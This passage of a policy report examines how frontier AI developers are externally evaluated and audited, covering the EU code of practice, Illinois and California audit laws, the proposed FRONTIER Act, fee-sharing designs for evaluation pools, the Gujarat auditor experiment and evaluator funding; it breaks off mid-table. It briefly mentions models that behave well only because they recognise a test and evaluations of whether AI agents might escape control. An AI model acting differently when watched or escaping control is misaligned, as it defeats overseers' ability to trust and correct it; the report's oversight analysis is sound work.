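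The European Union combines a voluntary code with a legal duty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a developer can sign any of them. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has this potential if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

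A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a suitable risk assessment. The second is when the developer searched early and still failed to appoint qualified outsiders, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

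The second exception could matter a good deal because qualified evaluators are scarce. If five developers all needed biosecurity testers in the same month, the last to ask might find none available. A reluctant developer could get the same result by advertising terms that no good evaluator would accept, and a regulator would have to look carefully to tell the two cases apart.

When the European Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

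Meta's refusal did not delay the other developers. Independent experts had drafted the code after consulting companies and many other groups, so no developer had a formal veto over the text, and each could sign without waiting for the rest. Letting developers sign individual chapters may even have increased outside evaluation. xAI objected to the other two chapters, and might have rejected the safety chapter as well if it had been required to accept or reject the whole code.

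The Act still applies to a developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta. Meta must evaluate any model with systemic risk, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also show the Commission that its own methods of doing this are adequate. But the Act does not itself require outside evaluators, so signatories have promised more on this point than the law requires.

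A developer cannot exclude outside evaluators entirely, because the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Duties and voluntary schemes in American law

Three American measures passed in 2026 all concern AI audits, but only the Illinois law requires a developer to have one.

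| Measure | Status | Who has a duty | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers | Hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Auditors | Register with the state and follow rules on independence and records | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Law | Organisations that want state recognition as verifiers | Meet the state's criteria | 1 January 2027 |
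| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | The largest frontier developers | Submit to review by independent verification organisations | Not in force |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must be competent and have access to people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

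The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

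The law requires an audit of compliance, which is different from testing a model. Each developer must write and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles ten subjects, including its use of outside evaluators, and the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied. If one developer's framework promises 20 days of outside testing before every release and the developer allows only 15, the auditor would have to report any material deviation, and the state could seek a penalty. If another developer promises outside testing "where feasible" and does none, the auditor might well find that it has complied.

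The least willing developer therefore can't refuse the audit, but it can write an undemanding framework to be audited against. Doing so doesn't weaken any other developer's framework. The law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so any material weakening would be visible.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer refused an audit five years in a row, and each year counted as one violation, it would owe at most $13 million. For the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum European penalty for the same company would be at least €15 million. A company that highly valued its secrecy might pay the penalties in Illinois,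 though it would also have to explain itself to customers and other regulators.

Accounts of the law leave it slightly unclear whether any state besides Illinois requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the audit duty as an Illinois addition to the New York and California models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first in the country to require annual audits, which fits either account.

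The two Californian laws regulate auditors. No developer needs an audit to do business in the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise.

Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon might not count. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the past 12 months.

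SB 813 sets up a more prestigious tier of state-recognised "independent verification organisations". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A developer still has some reason to use it, because an audit can help reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

On 18 September, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that his order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies, which would go much further than either law. In the order, Newsom also asked an expert group to recommend how to strengthen the existing rules.

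The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced on 23 July 2026, would create a federal audit duty. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with developer size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December.

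The federal auditor would have a harder job than the one in Illinois. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A developer could not pass simply by keeping a weak promise. OpenAI supports this requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

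### A floor under every developer

The case for a legal duty is easiest to see with the three developers that would accept 20, 10 and 4 days of testing. If *f* is a legal minimum, each developer's model gets

*y*ᵢ = max(*f*, *x*ᵢ),

so a minimum of 10 days raises the third developer's figure and leaves the other two alone. This works only if the willing developers keep doing more than they have to, and if lawmakers set the minimum above what the least willing developer already offers.

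| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 20 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| Minimum of 10 days | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Minimum of 4 days | 20 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| Minimum of 10 days that becomes the norm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In the last row, the law has reduced the total amount of testing. However, an evaluator could now compare all three models over 10 days instead of 4. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much safety comes from the most careful developer and how much from the least careful one.

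None of the American laws sets a minimum number of days for an audit. Illinois requires an annual audit but lets the auditor and the developer decide how long it lasts. The audit also doesn't have to come before a model's release, so it wouldn't have given SecureBio the time it lacked with OpenAI's Astra model.

The law can also fail to cover the least willing developer. A company with a very capable model but revenue of $400 million has no audit duty in Illinois. A covered company could leave the state, but that would be expensive if other states adopted the same rule. Lawmakers told WTOP News that Illinois, California and New York together represent about 40% of the American AI market. The rules that the three states have in common cover that share, but they don't yet include the annual audit.

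#### Bargaining before the law passes

A company that cannot refuse a law can still try to weaken it. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that, during the bill's passage, lawmakers moved its effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. A year's delay for every developer is the kind of pace-setting the hypothesis predicts. But CBS News does not attribute the delay to any company, and regulators may also have needed the time.

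California offers a more suggestive example. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, argued that companies could use impact assessments and risk management programmes instead of outside audits. In a letter about SB 813, BSA welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and the state's task of developing minimum safety standards, and made clear that no developer had to undergo an audit. OpenAI supported both Californian laws, but BSA still opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The result was closer to what the reluctant side wanted, though it is unclear whether BSA's objections caused this or whether OpenAI would have supported a stricter version.

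TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit duty in an Illinois bill, but the state House passed the bill by 110 votes to none. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the bill. A legislature can impose a duty over a company's objection, and the company cannot then withdraw as a member of a voluntary pool can.

#### Box-ticking and weak auditors

TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Others worry that auditors will work through a checklist and never find out whether the models are safe. It is hard to fix either problem without making the other worse. Auditors can check a list of required documents consistently, but developers can produce those documents without reducing any risk. A judgement about catastrophic risk is more useful, though two good auditors might disagree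 about it.

Outside certification of chemical companies' management systems had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, which is a reason to take the risk of box-ticking seriously. Illinois auditors will also examine management systems. The law requires them to assess internal controls in detail and explain any material deviation, which is more informative than a certificate, but it doesn't require them to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

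Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered TechNet by pointing to the large accounting firms and a growing number of small specialist firms. Accounting firms could check whether a committee met and whether someone signed off a release, but it is less clear that they could tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The specialists who could do that are already scarce, and the law will increase demand for them.

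The FRONTIER Act's supporters also argue that licensing would discourage lenient auditing. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, explains that the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work did not hold up in practice. But a lenient verifier and a good one may have identical records until a catastrophe happens, when revoking a licence would be too late to prevent the harm. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more power to make companies close gaps early.

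Competition between verifiers could also work against the public if developers choose the least demanding one. The government would have to examine the verifiers' work closely enough to notice, and it would need some of the same scarce experts to do so.

#### When the minimum becomes the norm

There is some evidence that a low common standard can give a developer an excuse to do less. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the White House Accord, not its chief executive's more demanding promise. A law could be an even better excuse, since "we comply with the law" sounds more impressive than "we comply with a pledge". Illinois can also fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a developer might write a less ambitious one.

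However, two weeks after signing the Accord, Anthropic agreed terms with METR that went far beyond it. The Illinois law had also passed by then. Neither the Accord nor the law seems to have discouraged Anthropic from doing more, but the audit duty had not yet started, and its effect on voluntary work may not appear until 2028 or later.

The legal minimum has also risen. MultiState notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and that OpenAI has endorsed this growing set of state laws as a basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois copied the earlier laws and added the annual audit. If the next state copies Illinois and adds a minimum testing period before release, the most ambitious legislature will set the pace, at least for companies that want to sell there.

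Federal law could stop that. The FRONTIER Act came from a wider package that would bar states from regulating how developers build AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of all three states under federal control. Developers could still do more than Congress required, but a fourth state could no longer require them to.

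## Paying for evaluators and deciding who picks them

Illinois will require large developers to have an audit every year, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. If developers pooled their money instead, those that gain little from evaluation could pay less, so fewer of them would leave. Pooling could also free evaluators from depending on the company they evaluate.

A pool can share costs fairly without assigning evaluators impartially. For example, five developers could split the costs while each still hired the evaluator it found most agreeable. A pool could also assign evaluators impartially but charge every member the same fee, and lose the members that gain least.

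### Shares that keep every member in

In the earlier example, a service costs 100 and is worth 45, 40, 30, 20 and 10 to its five members. Equal shares drove out the member that valued it at 10, and the others followed. Suppose each member instead pays

*p*ᵢ = *C* × *v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ),

where *C* is the cost of the service and *v*ᵢ is what it is worth to member *i*. The total value is 145, so every member pays 100/145, or about 69%, of what the service is worth to it.

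| Value to the member | Equal share | Gain or loss | Proportional share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 25 | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 27.6 | 12.4 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

All five now gain by staying. The larger members pay more than they would under equal shares, but equal shares would have caused the service to collapse. They also have no reason to expel the smallest member, unless serving it costs more than the 6.9 it pays.

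Keeping each fee below what membership is worth to that member matters more than the exact formula. Fees of 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 would also cover the cost and keep everyone in.

However, this works only if a member that leaves loses the service. Suppose the largest member could leave and still enjoy 80% of the benefit, because evaluating its rivals' models makes an industry-wide scandal less likely. It would gain 36 outside the pool without paying anything, compared with 14 inside it. If the service survives its departure, a member paying a proportional share will stay only if it would lose at least 69% of the benefit by leaving. A pool can withhold an evaluator's time and a place in its published reports from a developer that leaves, but that developer would still benefit from a safer industry.

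### Why members understate their value

The formula also requires knowing what the service is worth to each member, and members have a reason to lie if the pool asks them. If the largest member claims that the service is worth 5 to it instead of 45, while the others tell the truth, the declared values add up to 105 and its share falls from 31.0 to 4.8. The others pay 38.1, 28.6, 19.0 and 9.5, which is still slightly less than the service is worth to each of them, so they stay.

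The second-largest member can also declare 5. The declared values then add up to only 70, and the group will conclude that the service is not worth its cost of 100.

Under the pivotal mechanism, a rule from economics, each member always does best by declaring truthfully what the service is worth to it. The group provides the service if the declared values cover its cost, and each member pays only the part of the cost that the other members' declared values fail to cover. A member can't reduce its payment by declaring less, because the payment depends only on what the others declare. In this example, though, whichever member is left out, the others' values add up to at least 100, so no member pays anything and a government or a donor has to cover the whole 100.

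### Fees by revenue, computing power or models tested

A pool of developers would therefore probably base its fees on something it could check.

Revenue is the most familiar basis, and auditors already verify it for companies listed on a stock exchange. But it can be a poor guide to what a company gains from AI evaluation. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn theirs from AI. Suppose the five members above have 50%, 25%, 15%, 8% and 2% of the group's revenue, and the largest values the service at 45. Its fee would be 50, so it would leave. The next largest would then owe 50 for a service worth 40 to it and would leave too, and the pool would unravel from the top instead of the bottom.

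A cap would prevent this. If no member can owe more than 40 and the others split the remainder by revenue, the fees are 40, 30, 18, 9.6 and 2.4, and everyone stays. The Bangladesh Accord also based its fees on company size and capped them.

Fees based on the computing power used to train models would fall more directly on the developers of the most capable systems. Illinois already uses computing power to help decide which developers need an audit. But developers have the best records of how much they used, and might dispute which experiments count towards a model. A developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would also pay less.

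Charging for each model tested would best match the evaluator's extra costs, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer models. If the charge were $2 million per model, a developer that submitted six versions in a year would pay $12 million, while one that submitted only its flagship would pay $2 million. The second developer would save money by withholding the intermediate and internal versions that evaluators have had trouble seeing.

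A pool could avoid this by charging members an annual fee based on their size and nothing per test. The fee would pay for staff and for building the tests, and each developer would supply computing time on its own models. A member would then save almost nothing by declining a test, though it might still decline for other reasons, such as secrecy.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how much it matters who picks and pays an auditor. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, although a proper audit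 of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. These safeguards did not stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. According to the economists' companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports profitably.

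The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. In the comparison group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the economists and the state's pollution regulator changed four things:

- The economists assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
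- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the comparison group, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal pollution limit. Auditors reported that 93% of readings for particles in boiler smoke met the standard, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

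Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed scheme than at plants that had hired them directly. The reform therefore changed how these auditors behaved, and did not merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The clearest reductions were in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, so the result on pollution is less secure than the result on honest reporting.

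#### Parts that cannot be separated

Each plant in the reformed scheme got an assigned auditor, a central payer and back-checks all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the bonus started for every auditor in the scheme at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at plants outside the scheme, though not at plants inside it, which is tentative evidence that back-checks also mattered.

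Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant chooses, an auditor can still win work through a reputation for leniency. If the pool assigns auditors but nobody checks their readings, a plant can offer a bribe. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor has to skip measurements. A pool of AI developers that adopted only central payment would be trying a reform untested in Gujarat and, as far as is known, in AI.

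The experiment also does not test whether the audited companies would pay into a pool, because the economists raised the money themselves. The law required plants to submit audits, but around 30% in each group failed to do so, and the reform made no clear difference to that share. Stricter auditing neither drove many plants away nor brought in those that were already avoiding audits.

The regulator's penalties gave plant owners a reason to care what the auditors wrote. In the year before the study, the regulator had disconnected the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants. More inspections alone achieved less. A second experiment, described in the companion report, doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

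Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working on the sample in the first year, and any of them could measure the same pollutants in the same way. SecureBio cannot replace METR in a study of whether AI agents might escape control. Back-checks would be harder too, because two good evaluators may disagree about what a model would do outside a test, while a second team can re-measure the smoke from a boiler. They could still work for simpler questions, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it described and reported the scores correctly.

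### What developers and donors pay now

The AI Safety Fund is the only pool that several leading developers have paid into. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts its size at a little over $10 million. The fund gives research grants, including some for work on standardised evaluations by outsiders, and chose its latest recipients from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

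The fund works more like a research council than a body that pays auditors. It gives researchers grants to develop better tests, but a grant does not oblige any of the fund's backers to give the researcher access to an unreleased model. A developer can therefore decline both to contribute to the fund and to take part in an evaluation. The fund has also become less independent of the developers. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, administered it until announcing its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum, the developers' industry body, has run it since.

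On 18 September 2026, Anthropic said that Accenture, a consulting company, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to assess and attack its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly 20 times the size of the whole AI Safety Fund.

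Anthropic chose Accenture and will fund its work directly. It cited the urgency of the work and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". This is only a preference, since Anthropic gave no date for the change and cannot create a pool alone. Until then, Accenture could lose at least $200 million a year if it displeases Anthropic. But Accenture is also investing its own money and presumably hopes to sell similar work elsewhere, so a reputation for missing serious problems would also hurt its business. Gujarat's auditors faced the same two pressures, and most evidently gave in to their clients.

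OpenAI has compensated outside testers with a mix of direct payment and credits for using its models. News accounts of its four agreements in November give no amounts. OpenAI chooses the organisations and, according to Mother Jones, in many cases also approves each member of their teams. There can be good security reasons for this, but a company that can reject individuals could keep out the most sceptical ones even if a pool paid their salaries.

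METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million. METR does accept free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This makes it somewhat dependent on those developers, because they could withdraw access, but less than payment would.

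Given these sums, money no longer seems to be the main constraint on METR, although it may be for smaller evaluators. Trained people are harder to find. During the Hugging Face investigation, the three outside researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered "significantly worse" than humans in judgement and reliability. A larger pool could pay to train more evaluators, but the training would take time to have any effect.

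METR's experience also shows that refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent of a developer. A concern about future invitations, unrelated to payment, influenced its report with Redwood on the Hugging Face attack. A pool that pays evaluators but leaves developers free to refuse them access would not remove this pressure.

### A fund that chooses the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They modeled it on Germany's TÜV inspection system. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association that would inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, whose inspectors now check products ranging from cars to medical devices.

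Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, the contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and choose and pay them. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to stop working with it after a set period.

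When developers pay a fixed rate instead of splitting a fixed cost, one developer's departure doesn't raise the others' fees. Suppose five developers spend $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. At 0.05%, they pay $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, or $150 million in total. If the largest leaves, the fund shrinks to $100 million, but the remaining members avoid the rising bills that destroyed the pool in the five-member example. They may still leave if $100 million is too little to run useful assessments.

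Capital spending is an awkward basis, however. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, while the cloud company spends billions on data centres that serve many customers. The formula would need to count rent and exclude computers that others use.

A developer can decline to join the fund, because nothing in the proposal compels it to pay. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But because the fund is voluntary, a company can avoid its sanctions by leaving. The fund's founders could discourage this by collecting several years' fees in advance, so that a member that left after a bad report would lose that money.

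### A federal clearinghouse

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. The money would come from an "opt-in industry fee structure". They compare this with financial auditing, where an independent board accredits the auditors. They prefer supervised private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

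The clearinghouse would be closer to the Gujarat reform than the AI Safety Fund is, because developers would not choose or pay their auditors directly. But the fee is opt-in, so a developer that wanted a lenient auditor could stay out and keep hiring one, unless another law required it to join.

Fathom's model of licensed private verifiers is also optional. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn "a trusted signal" and more legal certainty. Competition between verifiers could reward leniency, and a clearinghouse that assigned them to companies would remove that reward.

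| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | May a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropists | The fund, for research grants | Yes |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Yes |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Not reported | OpenAI, with each evaluator's agreement | Yes |
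| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | No, if the law covers it |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposal) | Developers, perhaps with philanthropists | The fund | Yes |
| Federal clearinghouse (proposal) | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Yes |
| Licensed verifiers (Fathom's proposal) | Not specified | The developer, from a licensed list | Yes |

Illinois requires developers to be audited but lets them choose the auditor. Under the fund and the clearinghouse, developers can't choose the auditor, but they don't have to take part. Gujarat's reform both required audits by law and assigned the auditors. The nearest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's power to appoint its own experts to examine a model, but the Commission uses this power at its discretion rather than for yearly audits.

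An opt-in scheme with assigned evaluators is likely to attract the wrong developers, because the better it prevents companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the less it appeals to companies that want to do so. If three of five developers joined, the public could learn more about those three, and the other two would go on as before. Their absence would hold back the evaluation of their rivals only if the fund needed their money to operate.

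Insurers could also help choose the auditors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now promotes AI audits, suggested in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that insurers might require an audit before they cover companies that rely on AI models. An insurer loses money if an auditor misses a danger and an accident follows, so it has a better reason than the developer to choose a strict auditor. But this gives it a reason to prevent only the losses it would have to cover. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some AI risks are global and unlike those insurers normally handle, and that insurance would need the support of clear liability laws.

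### Dependence on donors

If developers shouldn't pay evaluators, donors can, but donors may also have an interest in the results. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes this argument against the evaluators who signed September's open letter on independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and the member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that create evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

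One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists have funded much of the work on AI safety. Another example is a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell paid for inspections of oil companies through a charity.

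METR has answered a similar criticism from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, The Straits Times reports. It also rejects donations from ordinary employees of frontier developers, according to *METR*, its page on the fundraising site Every.org. METR says in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy.

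This reply deals with the most direct conflicts. A developer cannot threaten to stop paying METR, and having many donors would make it easier for METR to lose one. But neither of METR's two rules covers people who own shares in a developer without working there, and they are the people who concern Bak-Coleman most. He expects defenders to say that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he objects to the structure, and that an evaluator's oversight is legitimate only if the public believes the evaluator is independent.

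He has a point about trust. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which he quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Reasonable outsiders might well disagree about whether a donor with a large stake in Anthropic would reduce their trust that much.

His evidence shows connections, but not that any donor changed a finding. METR has publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. Donors' interests also differ. An investor in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might be more inclined to fund an evaluator that finds alarming results.

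Evaluators also disagree about whose money they can safely accept. AVERI, Brundage's institute for promoting audits, raised $7.5 million, and The Decoder reports that some of it came from employees of AI companies. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. METR would have refused those donations. An employee who pays for scrutiny of their employer is not in the same position as a factory paying for a clean audit, but outsiders cannot easily check a donor's motives.

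Gujarat's back-checks suggest a better way to settle the argument than mapping connections. Evaluators with different sources of money, such as METR, Accenture and a government institute, could separately assess the same model with the same access. If the donor-funded evaluator's findings were consistently milder or more alarming than the others', its funding would be a plausible explanation. At Gujarat's rate of one in five, an industry with ten assessments a year would need to repeat two.

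## Starting with the willing developers

A developer that dislikes a shared fund or an assigned evaluator can decline to join. Its rivals can still go ahead if they design the arrangement to work without it. There are roughly four ways to do this:

- A subgroup starts first, and others may join later.
- Every member accepts a small required core and adds whatever extras it wants.
- Evaluators grade each evaluation by how much assurance it gives, so members can go to different levels under one scheme.
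- Developers sign a commitment that takes effect only once enough of them have signed, which is a participation threshold.

Under separate contracts, the three developers that would accept 20, 10 and 4 days of testing would already get those amounts. A shared design can add tests that several models undergo in the same way, without limiting every developer to 4 days.

| Design | Terms | Common tests | What the third developer can still do |
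|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | The first two developers agree on 10 days | 10 days for two models | Keep its model out of the comparison |
| Core with extras | All three accept 4 days, and each may add more | 4 days for three models | Veto a longer core |
| Graded levels | Evaluators certify 4, 10 or 20 days | 4 days for three models, 10 days for two | Stay at the lowest level |
| Threshold | 10 days, once any two developers sign | 10 days for two models | Refuse to sign, without stopping the others |

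A required core leaves the least willing developer the most power, because it must accept whatever the core contains. The willing developers could write the core before inviting it, or keep the core small but useful. For example, each member might have to disclose only how many days its evaluators got. (The European code, with its separate chapters, offers options without any core.)

### Growing a group from a pair

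In the original minimum-effort experiments, large groups fell to the lowest effort, while fixed pairs usually reached the highest. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* tested whether a successful pair could grow into a successful large group. Each session had 12 students, who again chose efforts from 1 to 7. Every payoff was $0.40 lower than in the original experiments, so each player earned $0.30 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost $0.30.

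In five control sessions, all 12 students played from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students played alone for several rounds before Weber added the rest, almost always one at a time and on a schedule everyone knew. The newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round. Five of these nine groups kept a lowest effort of at least 3 for two or more rounds after reaching full size, and three of the five managed 7.

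Weber also ran three sessions in which the newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. All three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. So slow growth helped only when the newcomers knew what the group had achieved and the existing members were aware that the newcomers knew it.

Even with this knowledge, growth often failed. In three of the nine groups, the lowest effort was already 1 when the group reached 12 members. Members of one of these groups seem to have expected effort to drop by one each time somebody joined, and they began to lower their own efforts in advance. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak if each session counts as a single observation. In a related experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide when to add players. All four managers expanded too fast at first, but two started again more slowly and reached 12 members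 with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

This suggests starting with two AI developers that already give evaluators good access, publishing their terms, and admitting others one by one. American government testing grew from two developers to five, although they had no common minimum to meet. However, Weber's students had identical payoffs, and all of them did best when everybody chose 7. Slow growth reassured students who feared that others would choose lower numbers, but it would do much less about a developer that doesn't want evaluation at all.

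### Leaving out low contributors

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let some players exclude a colleague who chose 1, which Weber's players could not do. Volunteers played in groups of 8 or 24 for 30 rounds. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the others, players also chose their partners each round, and two people interacted only if both wanted to. A player's payoff then depended on the lowest effort among their own partners and rose with the number of partners. A player whom everyone else rejected earned nothing.

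| Group size | Partners | Number of groups | Average effort | Average lowest effort |
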